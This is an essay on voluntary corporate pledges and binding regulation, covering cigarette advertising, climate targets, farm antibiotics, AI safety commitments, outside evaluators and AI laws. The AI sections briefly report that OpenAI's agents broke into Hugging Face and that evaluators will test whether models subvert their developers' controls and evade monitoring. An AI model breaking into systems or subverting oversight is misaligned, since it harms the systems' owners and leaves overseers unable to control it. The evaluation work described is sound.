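A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company or industry that no law requires or enforces, so it can come long before a court could order the same change. Cigarette makers, banks, drug companies and AI developers have made such pledges, and many broke or dropped them with few consequences. The most effective pledge concerned antibiotics for livestock. As soon as a few drug companies had carried it out, it legally bound thousands of farmers.

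### Why companies make pledges and when they keep them

Companies often make pledges to prevent a law from passing. Suppose a proposed law would cost an industry $100 million and has a 60% chance of passing. A $20 million pledge that lowers the chance to 30% reduces the law's expected cost by $30 million, so it is worth making. If politicians then lose interest and the law is unlikely to pass either way, keeping the pledge costs $20 million and gains the industry little.

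A pledge can also reassure customers and investors, or let competitors agree on a precaution that none would take alone. Whether such an agreement holds depends on how soon the others notice cheating. Suppose a company earns an extra $30 million a year by secretly breaking a joint promise. Once its competitors notice, they stop keeping the promise too, which leaves the company $10 million a year worse off than if everyone had kept it. Over 20 years, ignoring discounting, cheating is profitable if it stays hidden for more than five years. If competitors notice after one year, the company gains $30 million and then loses $190 million. If they notice after ten years, it gains $300 million and loses $100 million.

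Economists expect pledges to last when outsiders can see what companies do, when few companies take part, and when governments could credibly regulate instead. Having few companies helps because each can watch the others, and because one company breaking its pledge matters enough to provoke a response.

After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme without inspections. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members reduced their pollution more slowly. Companies with worse records may have had more reason to join, but membership did not make them catch up.

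### Cigarette advertising

In January 1964, a week after the Surgeon General's committee reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements. In April the cigarette companies announced their own advertising code, promising not to aim advertisements at people under 21 and to use only models who looked at least 25. An administrator could fine a company up to $100,000 for violations. The next year, Congress required a warning on packets but barred the FTC until 1969 from requiring one in advertisements. The companies had many allies in Congress, so the code may not have decided the outcome, but those allies could cite it when arguing against regulation.

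Anyone could check how old a model in a cigarette advertisement looked, but it was much harder to show that a company had aimed the advertisement at teenagers, because they watched the same evening television as their parents. In *Promises, Promises* (1994), the marketing researcher Richard Pollay found that cigarette commercials continued to reach large numbers of young people.

The companies renewed their promises about young people in 1990, while R. J. Reynolds was advertising Camel cigarettes with a cartoon camel. In US government surveys, the share of teenage smokers who usually bought Camels rose from 8% in 1989 to 13% in 1993. Reynolds denied that it was trying to attract children and retired the character in 1997, shortly before the settlement with the states banned cartoons. Philip Morris then ran a campaign urging teenagers not to smoke. Farrelly and colleagues (2002) found that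 teenagers who had seen it were, if anything, more open to smoking, though a survey cannot show that the campaign was the cause.

### Corporate climate targets

Climate targets look easier to check because they have numbers and dates. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, the largest collector of such data. They included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

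| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared, with no outcome disclosed | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Finnair promised in 2017 to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% by 2020, but when 2020 came, it did not mention that target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

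Some companies drop a target to adopt a more ambitious one, so a vanished target is not always a concealed failure. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for vanished targets that had promised a fixed reduction in total emissions, and 63% of those would have failed. If the same share applied to all 320 vanished targets, about 28% of the companies would have missed their targets, rather than the 8.5% that reported doing so.

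Announcing targets improved companies' media coverage and environmental ratings, but missing them had no significant effect on share prices, ratings or shareholder proposals. Companies that missed their targets disclosed this in only a third of their sustainability reports. The three whose failures made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan, had all disclosed them, so what little penalty there was fell on companies that had been open about failing.

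A success rate above 60% does not show that the targets led companies to cut emissions. Companies that met their targets did not cut emissions significantly more than those whose targets disappeared, and the study had no comparison group of companies without targets. Some of the successful companies may have promised only what they already expected to do.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with 43 banks that promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and it grew to more than 140. In *Business as usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found that the banks that had signed did not reduce lending to polluting industries any more than other banks did. Several Republican state attorneys general suggested that the joint promise might violate antitrust law. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, soon after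 the presidential election, and large British and Swiss banks followed. The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025 and closed the alliance that October.

The collapse did not spread to every climate pledge. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net-zero targets grew that year and that few companies, countries or regions had withdrawn theirs. This is evidence that announcing a target remains attractive, but not that the targets will be met. Many are due in 2050, when few of the executives who set them will still be in charge.

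### Antibiotics for livestock

Farmers have long given healthy animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed ending this use of penicillin and tetracyclines, but the industry resisted, and the agency formally dropped the proposal in 2011. To force the change, the FDA would have had to contest each product in a separate legal hearing.

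Instead, the FDA asked the drug companies in a 2013 document called Guidance 213 to remove growth promotion from the labels of antibiotics important in human medicine, and to put the feed and water versions under veterinary control, within three years. All 26 companies agreed. Of the 292 product approvals affected, they withdrew 84 and changed the rest.

The FDA reported livestock sales of medically important antibiotics of 9.7 million kg in 2015, 8.4 million in 2016 and 5.6 million in 2017, a 33% fall in the first year of the new labels. Some of the earlier decline came from chicken companies that were already changing their practices, but the label changes are the most likely main cause of the 2017 fall, given its size and timing.

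Guidance 213 met all the theoretical conditions for a voluntary pledge to work. Only 26 companies had to act, anyone could read the new labels, and the FDA could return to formal proceedings against a company that refused. It also differed from an ordinary pledge because American law forbids farmers to put drugs in feed for purposes not on the label. Once the companies had changed their labels, using the drugs to promote growth was illegal, and no company could quietly reverse the change when attention moved elsewhere.

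Antibiotic sales then stopped falling. They rose 9% in 2018, stayed near 6 million kg until 2023, and rose about 16% in 2024, though they remained well below the 2015 peak. The new labels still allowed farmers to use antibiotics to prevent disease in healthy animals, sometimes with no limit on duration. A farmer could therefore give much the same drug for a different stated reason, which sales figures do not record.

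Food companies' promises proved easier to withdraw. Tyson Foods stopped promising chicken raised with "no antibiotics ever" in 2023, and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A did the same in 2024. Both still exclude antibiotics important in human medicine, so the direct harm to public health is probably small. A missed promise by McDonald's matters more, because it concerned beef, and cattle receive about 40% of the medically important antibiotics sold for American livestock. The company said in 2018 that by the end of 2020 it would set targets for reducing antibiotics in its beef, but it missed that deadline.

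### AI commitments from 2023 to early 2026

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Apple signed in July 2024. The companies did not have to report what they did, and the first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available.

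Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

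A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have acted. A company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish. The high scores are also uncertain, because a company earned points even for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be precise, suit each company's business and include public proof of compliance.

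At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below limits they had set. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. xAI had issued only a draft by the deadline and published its final framework in August 2025, about three months after its own target date. When the Paris summit ended, Anthropic welcomed the companies' plans but said governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

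Publishing a safety policy is much easier for a company than stopping work. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company describes as the first of its kind, included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

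There is a serious argument for Anthropic's revision of its promise to pause. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the danger may be almost as great, and less careful developers will have the leading models. But that was equally true in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The revision shows that a single company cannot be relied on to accept that disadvantage alone. Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on risk, which are easier for outsiders to check.

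### Letting outside evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These promises addressed the greatest weakness of earlier ones, which was that nobody outside a company could see whether it kept them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, does this kind of work and has an interest in more of it, but its point about timing is sound.

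Anthropic was the first to deliver on its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR staff had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR used inside access of this kind to find that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but the heavy redactions to its report show that the remaining limits still restrict what it can publish.

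Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

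OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations will examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain its own limits, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

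These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company was quietly abandoning his promise.

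OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, which it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably concludes that the chosen organisations are credible and the work is valuable, but that the programme does not fulfil the September promise. He adds that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting a different, weaker commitment it had made at the White House.

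### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, most of which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking.
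2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures the company acts on them.

This improves on the 2023 commitments, which provided for no monitoring. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties or supervising agency, sets no standards for auditors and does not require audit reports to be published. The public will be able to see that a company has appointed an auditor, but may not see what the auditor found. The named dangers are also mostly sudden, so a company could satisfy every layer without measuring whether its products displace young workers or weaken users' judgement.

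The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It met the companies on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee review by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most pledges, but as of early December none had passed.

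Coordination may bring the kind of legal trouble that threatened the banking alliance. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged agreement to slow AI development.

### When a pledge becomes law

The best argument for pledges is that they let companies try out a practice before legislators require it. A legislator who wants companies to publish safety frameworks can now read a dozen examples and see which parts are vague. New laws in California and New York require large developers to publish such frameworks, a practice that companies had tried voluntarily since 2023. Crowell & Moring point to a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles, and to a new California process for validating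 AI auditors. The signatories accepted that it may "over time" make sense to turn their commitments into law.

A pledge can also have some legal force without a new statute, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. But the threat of a deception case works best against precise promises, which gives companies a reason to make vague ones. A company can also avoid such a case by openly revising its policy before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

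The 1964 advertising code shows that a pledge may take the place of a law instead of preparing for one. Whether companies support legislation helps show which is happening. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal that Congress adopt recent and pending state laws nationally. That could extend protection to states without such laws, or weaken it if Congress also stopped states from going further.

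Companies that expect to follow a rule anyway have a selfish reason to support making it law, since the law would impose the same costs on their competitors. Legislators could use that support while it lasts. They could start with terms Anthropic has already accepted from METR, such as no company veto over findings and a public right to challenge redactions, and require them of developers that have made no such promise.

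## National rules that reduced smoking and antibiotic use

A law can cover every seller, smoker or farmer in a country, unlike a pledge, which binds only the companies that make it. Governments have used taxes, bans and marketing restrictions to reduce smoking. Denmark and the Netherlands cut antibiotic use on farms by recording how much each farm used and acting against the heaviest users. The first binding AI laws use only a few of these methods.

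### Cigarette taxes

A tax raises the price of cigarettes, so some smokers quit, others smoke less, and some teenagers never start. Economists measure the response by price elasticity:

E = percentage change in quantity bought / percentage change in price

In a 2011 review, the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated the price elasticity of demand for tobacco in rich countries at about −0.4, which means that a 10% price rise reduces sales by about 4%. Suppose a pack costs $8, including $3 of tax, and people buy 100 million packs a year. If the government adds 80 cents of tax, the price rises by 10% and sales fall to about 96 million packs. Tax revenue still grows, from $300 million to about $365 million, because the higher tax per pack more than makes up for the lost sales.

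To estimate consumption after a large price rise, it is better to multiply the original quantity by (new price / old price)^E, where E is the price elasticity. If E is −0.4, tripling the price cuts consumption by 36%. *Global Effects of Smoking, of Quitting, and of Taxing Tobacco* (Jha and Peto, 2014) reports that France roughly tripled its inflation-adjusted cigarette price between 1990 and 2005, and consumption halved. The fall beyond 36% may be due to France's advertising ban of the early 1990s, or to smokers who bought cigarettes abroad.

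Taxes have the strongest evidence of any tobacco measure because prices have changed at different times in many countries. But the response to higher prices varies. Smoking during pregnancy, for example, fell less than expected after US cigarette prices rose in 1998. Taxes also take a larger share of income from poor smokers who do not quit than from richer ones.

### Smoke-free laws, advertising bans and plain packs

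Smoke-free laws protect people from others' smoke and give smokers fewer places to smoke. Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in March 2006. *Smoke-free Legislation and Hospitalizations for Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Pell et al., 2008) compared admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies at nine Scottish hospitals in the ten months before the ban with those in the same months a year later. Admissions fell by 17%, compared with 4% in England, which had no ban yet. Non-smokers accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction.

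Sims and colleagues (2010) found that England's 2007 ban reduced emergency admissions for heart attacks by only 2.4%. Many English workplaces had already stopped people smoking indoors, so the law changed less. The Scottish figure may also include ordinary variation, since admissions there had fallen by as much as 9% in a single year before the ban. Both studies suggest that the bans helped, but 17% is probably too high an estimate for most countries.

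Advertising bans remove a prompt to start or continue smoking. *The effect of tobacco advertising bans on tobacco consumption* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 2000) compared 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992. Comprehensive bans reduced consumption, while partial bans had little or no effect. Companies can respond to a partial ban by moving their spending to marketing that remains legal, as American cigarette makers did after 1998.

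Where other tobacco advertising is illegal, the packet is one of the last places to advertise. In December 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packs, in a drab brown with the brand name in standard type. It enlarged the health warnings at the same time. A government review in 2016 reported that the share of people who smoked had averaged 19.4% before the change and 17.2% afterwards. An analysis commissioned for the review attributed about a quarter of that fall, 0.55 percentage points, to the plain packs and larger warnings combined. The estimate depends on a statistical model to separate their effect from that of tax rises.

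### Generational sales bans

The newest measure permanently bans the sale of tobacco to anyone born after a certain date. It prevents new people from taking up smoking but does not restrict existing smokers, so its effect on disease would take decades to appear.

In 2022 New Zealand passed a law banning tobacco sales to people born from 2009 onwards. A new government, which had counted on revenue from continued tobacco sales to help pay for tax cuts, repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. The Maldives began enforcing a ban in November 2025 for people born from 2007 onwards. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill, introduced in 2024, uses the same birth date as New Zealand's law. Under the bill, a British shop in 2040 could sell cigarettes to a 32-year-old but not to a 30-year-old. Critics object to treating adults differently by birth date and expect illegal sales to grow. No country has had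 such a ban long enough to measure its effect.

### How antibiotic use selects for resistance

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves more room for any that already carry a protective gene. Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant, and each course of treatment kills 99.9% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones. If both kinds then grow back at the same rate, each course multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by a thousand. The resistant share rises to 0.1% after the first course, half after the second and 99.9% after the third.

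Selection is usually slower than this, partly because the immune system kills resistant and susceptible bacteria alike. Resistant bacteria also often grow more slowly when the drug is absent, so their share can fall if people stop using it. But bacteria can pass resistance genes to other species, and genes for resistance to several drugs are often passed on together, so using one drug can preserve resistance to another.

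Each dose of an antibiotic makes the drug slightly less effective for everyone, which creates the same collective-action problem as pollution. But the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024) notes that lack of access to these drugs and to diagnostic tests causes more deaths than resistance does. A heavy tax on every dose could therefore kill people, so regulators first restricted the use of antibiotics to make healthy animals grow faster, which treated no disease.

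### Farm rules from the Swann report to the European ban

In 1969 a British committee chaired by the biologist Michael Swann recommended that farmers stop giving animals medically important antibiotics to promote growth. Britain restricted penicillin and tetracyclines in 1971. But vets could still prescribe them for whole herds, and companies sold other antibiotics as growth promoters. One of these, avoparcin, later proved to select for bacteria resistant to vancomycin, a drug that hospitals kept for serious infections.

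In the United States, Levy and colleagues (1976) gave chickens feed containing tetracycline. Within a week, almost all the birds' gut bacteria were resistant. Over the next five to six months, 31% of weekly samples from people on the farm contained mostly resistant bacteria, compared with 7% of samples from their neighbours. The Food and Drug Administration proposed its ban on growth promotion in 1977, but Congress told it to wait for more research. In 1980 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that existing studies neither proved nor disproved a danger to human health. Growth promotion stayed legal until Guidance 213.

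European governments acted on similar evidence. Sweden banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. The European Union banned one of them, avoparcin, in 1997, four more in 1999 and the rest in 2006. When the drug company Pfizer challenged one of the 1999 bans, a European court ruled in 2002 that governments may act before a risk is fully proven, but not on pure speculation. Since 2022 EU law has also prohibited routine use of antibiotics to prevent disease, which the American labels still allow.

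### Recorded use in Denmark and the Netherlands

Since 2000 Denmark has recorded the antibiotics that vets prescribe for each farm, by type of animal and age group. It had already limited the profit vets could make from selling the drugs. In 2010 it added the "yellow card" scheme, which sets a limit on pig farms' average use over nine months. Farmers who exceed the limit receive a warning and must reduce use. If they don't, they must pay for extra inspections and may eventually have to keep fewer pigs. Since 2016 a dose of the drugs most important to human medicine has counted as several ordinary doses towards the limit. Antibiotic use in Danish pigs fell by about a quarter between 2009 and 2011.

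Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) found that after Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, the share of one chicken gut bacterium resistant to vancomycin-type drugs fell from 73% to 6% in five years. In pigs, resistance barely changed at first because the gene for it was linked to a gene for resistance to tylosin, another growth promoter. It fell only after farmers used less tylosin.

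The Netherlands, which had been among Europe's heaviest users of antibiotics on farms, set targets to cut sales of these drugs from their 2009 level by 20% in 2011, 50% in 2013 and 70% in 2015. Each farm had to work with a single vet, and a new institute compared the antibiotic use of farms and vets with that of their peers. Those with the highest use had to change their practices. Sales had more than halved by 2013, but the 70% reduction took until about 2020. In chickens, the share of *E. coli* resistant to an important group of cephalosporins fell from around a fifth in the late 2000s to about 3% by 2014, after hatcheries stopped giving one of these drugs to chicks.

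Tang and colleagues (2017) combined studies of restrictions on antibiotic use in farming from many countries. Where restrictions applied, resistant bacteria were about 15 percentage points less common in animals and about 24 points less common in people. The human evidence is weaker and comes mostly from people who work with animals, so it does not show that resistance would fall by a similar amount in hospitals.

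### Deaths from resistance

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimates of the global harm from antibiotic resistance. It estimates that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance, meaning that they would have been avoided if drugs could have treated the resistant infections. It also estimates that 4.71 million deaths were associated with resistance, meaning that they would have been avoided if those infections had not happened at all.

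Associated deaths were almost as high in 1990, at 4.78 million, but several large changes since then offset each other. The table breaks down the change between 1990 and 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis is the life-threatening reaction that some infections cause.

| What changed | Effect on yearly associated deaths |
|---|---|
| Population grew | +1,740,000 |
| Population aged | +792,000 |
| Death rate from sepsis fell | −3,090,000 |
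| Mix of infections changed | −181,000 |
| Mix of bacteria causing them changed | +227,000 |
| More of those bacteria were resistant | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

Better prevention and care hid most of the damage from growing resistance. Deaths from resistant infections fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

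Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance in 2050, and 39.1 million between 2025 and 2050. Much of the increase comes from a larger and older population, since they expect the death rate at any given age to fall slightly. They also estimate that better care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, and that new drugs against one major group of bacteria could prevent 11.1 million. The 92 million includes deaths unrelated to resistance, so the two figures are not directly comparable. All of these estimates rely heavily on models, especially for countries with no data.

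Laboratory results give a more direct measure of resistance. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. Pharmaphorum's *WHO sounds alarm over rising tide of antibiotic resistance* reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that WHO monitored. But 48% of countries sent no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked systems to produce reliable data. Doctors may also be more likely to order a test when treatment has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is.

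Few countries have copied the Danish and Dutch systems. Obinna (2026), in *AMR* (antimicrobial resistance), reports that worldwide antimicrobial use in animals fell by only 3% between 2019 and 2024. Nearly half of countries have no law, or only a partial one, on antimicrobial use in animals and plants. The UN's food agency expects use in livestock to rise by almost 30% by 2040 without stronger prevention.

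### Paying for new drugs

New antibiotics could replace the ones that no longer work but rarely make money. Doctors rightly keep a new drug in reserve, so the company sells little of it while the patent lasts. The American firm Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after regulators approved its antibiotic. The number of antimicrobial projects at large research-based companies has fallen by 35% since 2021, according to Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026*. Ezeobi (2026), in *AMR Benchmark Finds Progress Against Superbugs but Urges Faster Action*, adds that eight small and medium-sized firms now have almost a quarter of the projects the benchmark counted.

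Under a subscription, a health system pays the company a fixed yearly sum for access to an antibiotic, however much doctors prescribe. Suppose a hospital system would normally buy 2,000 courses a year at $1,000 each. The company would earn $2 million and gain from every extra prescription. With a $15 million subscription, it earns the same whether doctors use 200 courses or 20,000, so it has no reason to promote the drug. England began paying for two antibiotics this way in 2022, at up to £10 million a year each. One country's payments cannot support the development of a drug, so other large buyers need to join.

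### The UN target and the evidence panel

In 2024 UN members promised to reduce deaths associated with antibiotic resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.46 million. The 2021 estimate was already almost halfway to this target, but pandemic precautions had temporarily reduced other infections. Naghavi and colleagues expect countries to miss the target unless they do more. Because the target counts deaths, countries could meet it by improving hospital care while resistance continued to spread. Only 11% of countries had budgeted money for their national plans on resistance when they made the promise.

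The UN members also asked for an independent scientific panel on resistance in 2025. A UN advisory group had first recommended one in 2019, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)*, gave a launch date of 10 December 2025. Obinna reports that officials now expect to launch it at a ministerial conference in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026. Under a draft that Global Strategy Lab (2025) describes, a committee of 30 experts would make the decisions, and governments would be less directly involved than in an earlier version. That would protect the panel's independence, but governments may find it easier to ignore findings they had no part in approving.

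### How experts sought political attention

*The challenges experts face during creeping crises* (Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado, 2024) compares how two UN bodies tried to get slow threats onto the political agenda. WHO took a formal, top-down approach to antibiotic resistance, with scientists in the lead. It raised awareness and offered well-supported solutions but was less successful at making resistance a political priority. The secretariat of the UN climate convention worked more informally and with many more kinds of groups, which helped form a broad coalition and kept climate change on the agenda.

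In his doctoral thesis, *The drivers of global attention in complex and creeping crises*, Zaman (2022) argues that lasting global attention requires a scientific basis, organised supporters, popular interest and polarisation. Early climate science was vague enough for different groups to interpret in their own way, and environmental organisations whose earlier causes had faded could take up climate change. Antibiotic resistance had no such organisations to take it up, and experts on it avoided polarisation because they thought it would obstruct a response.

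Climate change and antibiotic resistance differ in many other ways, so comparing these two cases cannot show that polarisation is necessary. A polarised country can also repeal its climate rules when power changes hands. Attention does not guarantee action either. Rubin and Baekkeskov (2023), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Problem Brokering in the Global Governance of AMR*, observe that growing global attention to resistance has not produced a matching increase in implementation. Denmark and the Netherlands reduced antibiotic use on farms without a mass movement, probably because they had to persuade and monitor only a few well-organised industries.

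### Binding AI laws

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027.

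California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI, and since August 2025 it has barred AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for supporting tasks. Since January 2026 it has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. The therapy law resembles the rules that put farm antibiotics under a vet's control.

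The closest equivalents to tobacco's warning labels are the rules for companion chatbots. A California law requires these chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. New York requires chatbots to remind all users during long conversations that they are not talking to a human. These rules at least address prolonged use, but nobody has measured their effect as Pell and colleagues measured the effect of Scotland's smoking ban.

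None of these laws taxes AI use or limits its total amount, and a general tax would discourage valuable uses, as a tax on antibiotics would. Requiring records like Denmark's would be more useful, since incident reports do not show how much people use AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore comply with that part of the law without looking for harm that builds up slowly. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to public health and society, so European regulators could ask developers for evidence about long-term use without a new law.

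## Why ozone depletion, leaded petrol and acid rain were controlled sooner than climate change

Governments have controlled some slow harms much faster than others. For each harm, the table gives the year researchers first published solid evidence of it, the year of an early national law that lasted, and the year by which the activity causing it had fallen by half.

| Harm | Solid evidence | Binding rule | Activity halved | Years from evidence to halving |
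|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1965 | 1973 | 1980 | 15 |
| Ozone depletion (world) | 1974 | 1978 | About 1993 | About 19 |
| Acid rain (US) | 1974 | 1990 | 2008 | 34 |
| Tobacco (US) | 1950 | 1965 | About 2005 | About 55 |
| Climate change (world) | 1979 | 1990 | Not yet | 47 so far |

All of these dates involve a choice:

- For leaded petrol, the evidence is the geochemist Clair Patterson's finding that Americans carried far more lead than people naturally would. The rule is the first US limit on lead in petrol, and by 1980 refiners were adding about half as much as in 1976.
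- For ozone, the evidence is the paper in which Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy it. The rule is the US ban on CFCs in most aerosol cans, and the last date refers to world production of the two main CFCs.
- For acid rain, the evidence is a paper by Gene Likens and Herbert Bormann on rain in the north-eastern United States. The rule is the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and the last date refers to sulphur dioxide from power plants, compared with 1990.
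- For tobacco, the dates are those of the first large studies of lung cancer, the law requiring warnings on packets, and the fall in adult smoking from 42% to 21%.
- For climate change, they are those of the Charney report and Finland's carbon tax, one of the first laws of its kind.

Other starting dates would change the lags a lot. The lag for ozone would be only 8 years if counted from 1985, when scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The lag for climate change would be 31 years so far if counted from 1995, when the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence. Leaded petrol would move from the fastest case to one of the slowest if its lag were counted from the first warnings.

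### Leaded petrol

In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines knocking. At a government conference the next year, public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good reason to ban the additive but called for more research. For the next four decades, the companies that made and used it paid for most of that research. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the conference.

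Lead came out of American petrol quickly in the 1970s partly because it damaged catalytic converters, which carmakers were starting to fit to meet limits on other exhaust gases. Lead coats the metal in a converter until it stops working, so the government required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Each new car that needed unleaded petrol reduced the market for lead, whatever its owner thought about the health risk.

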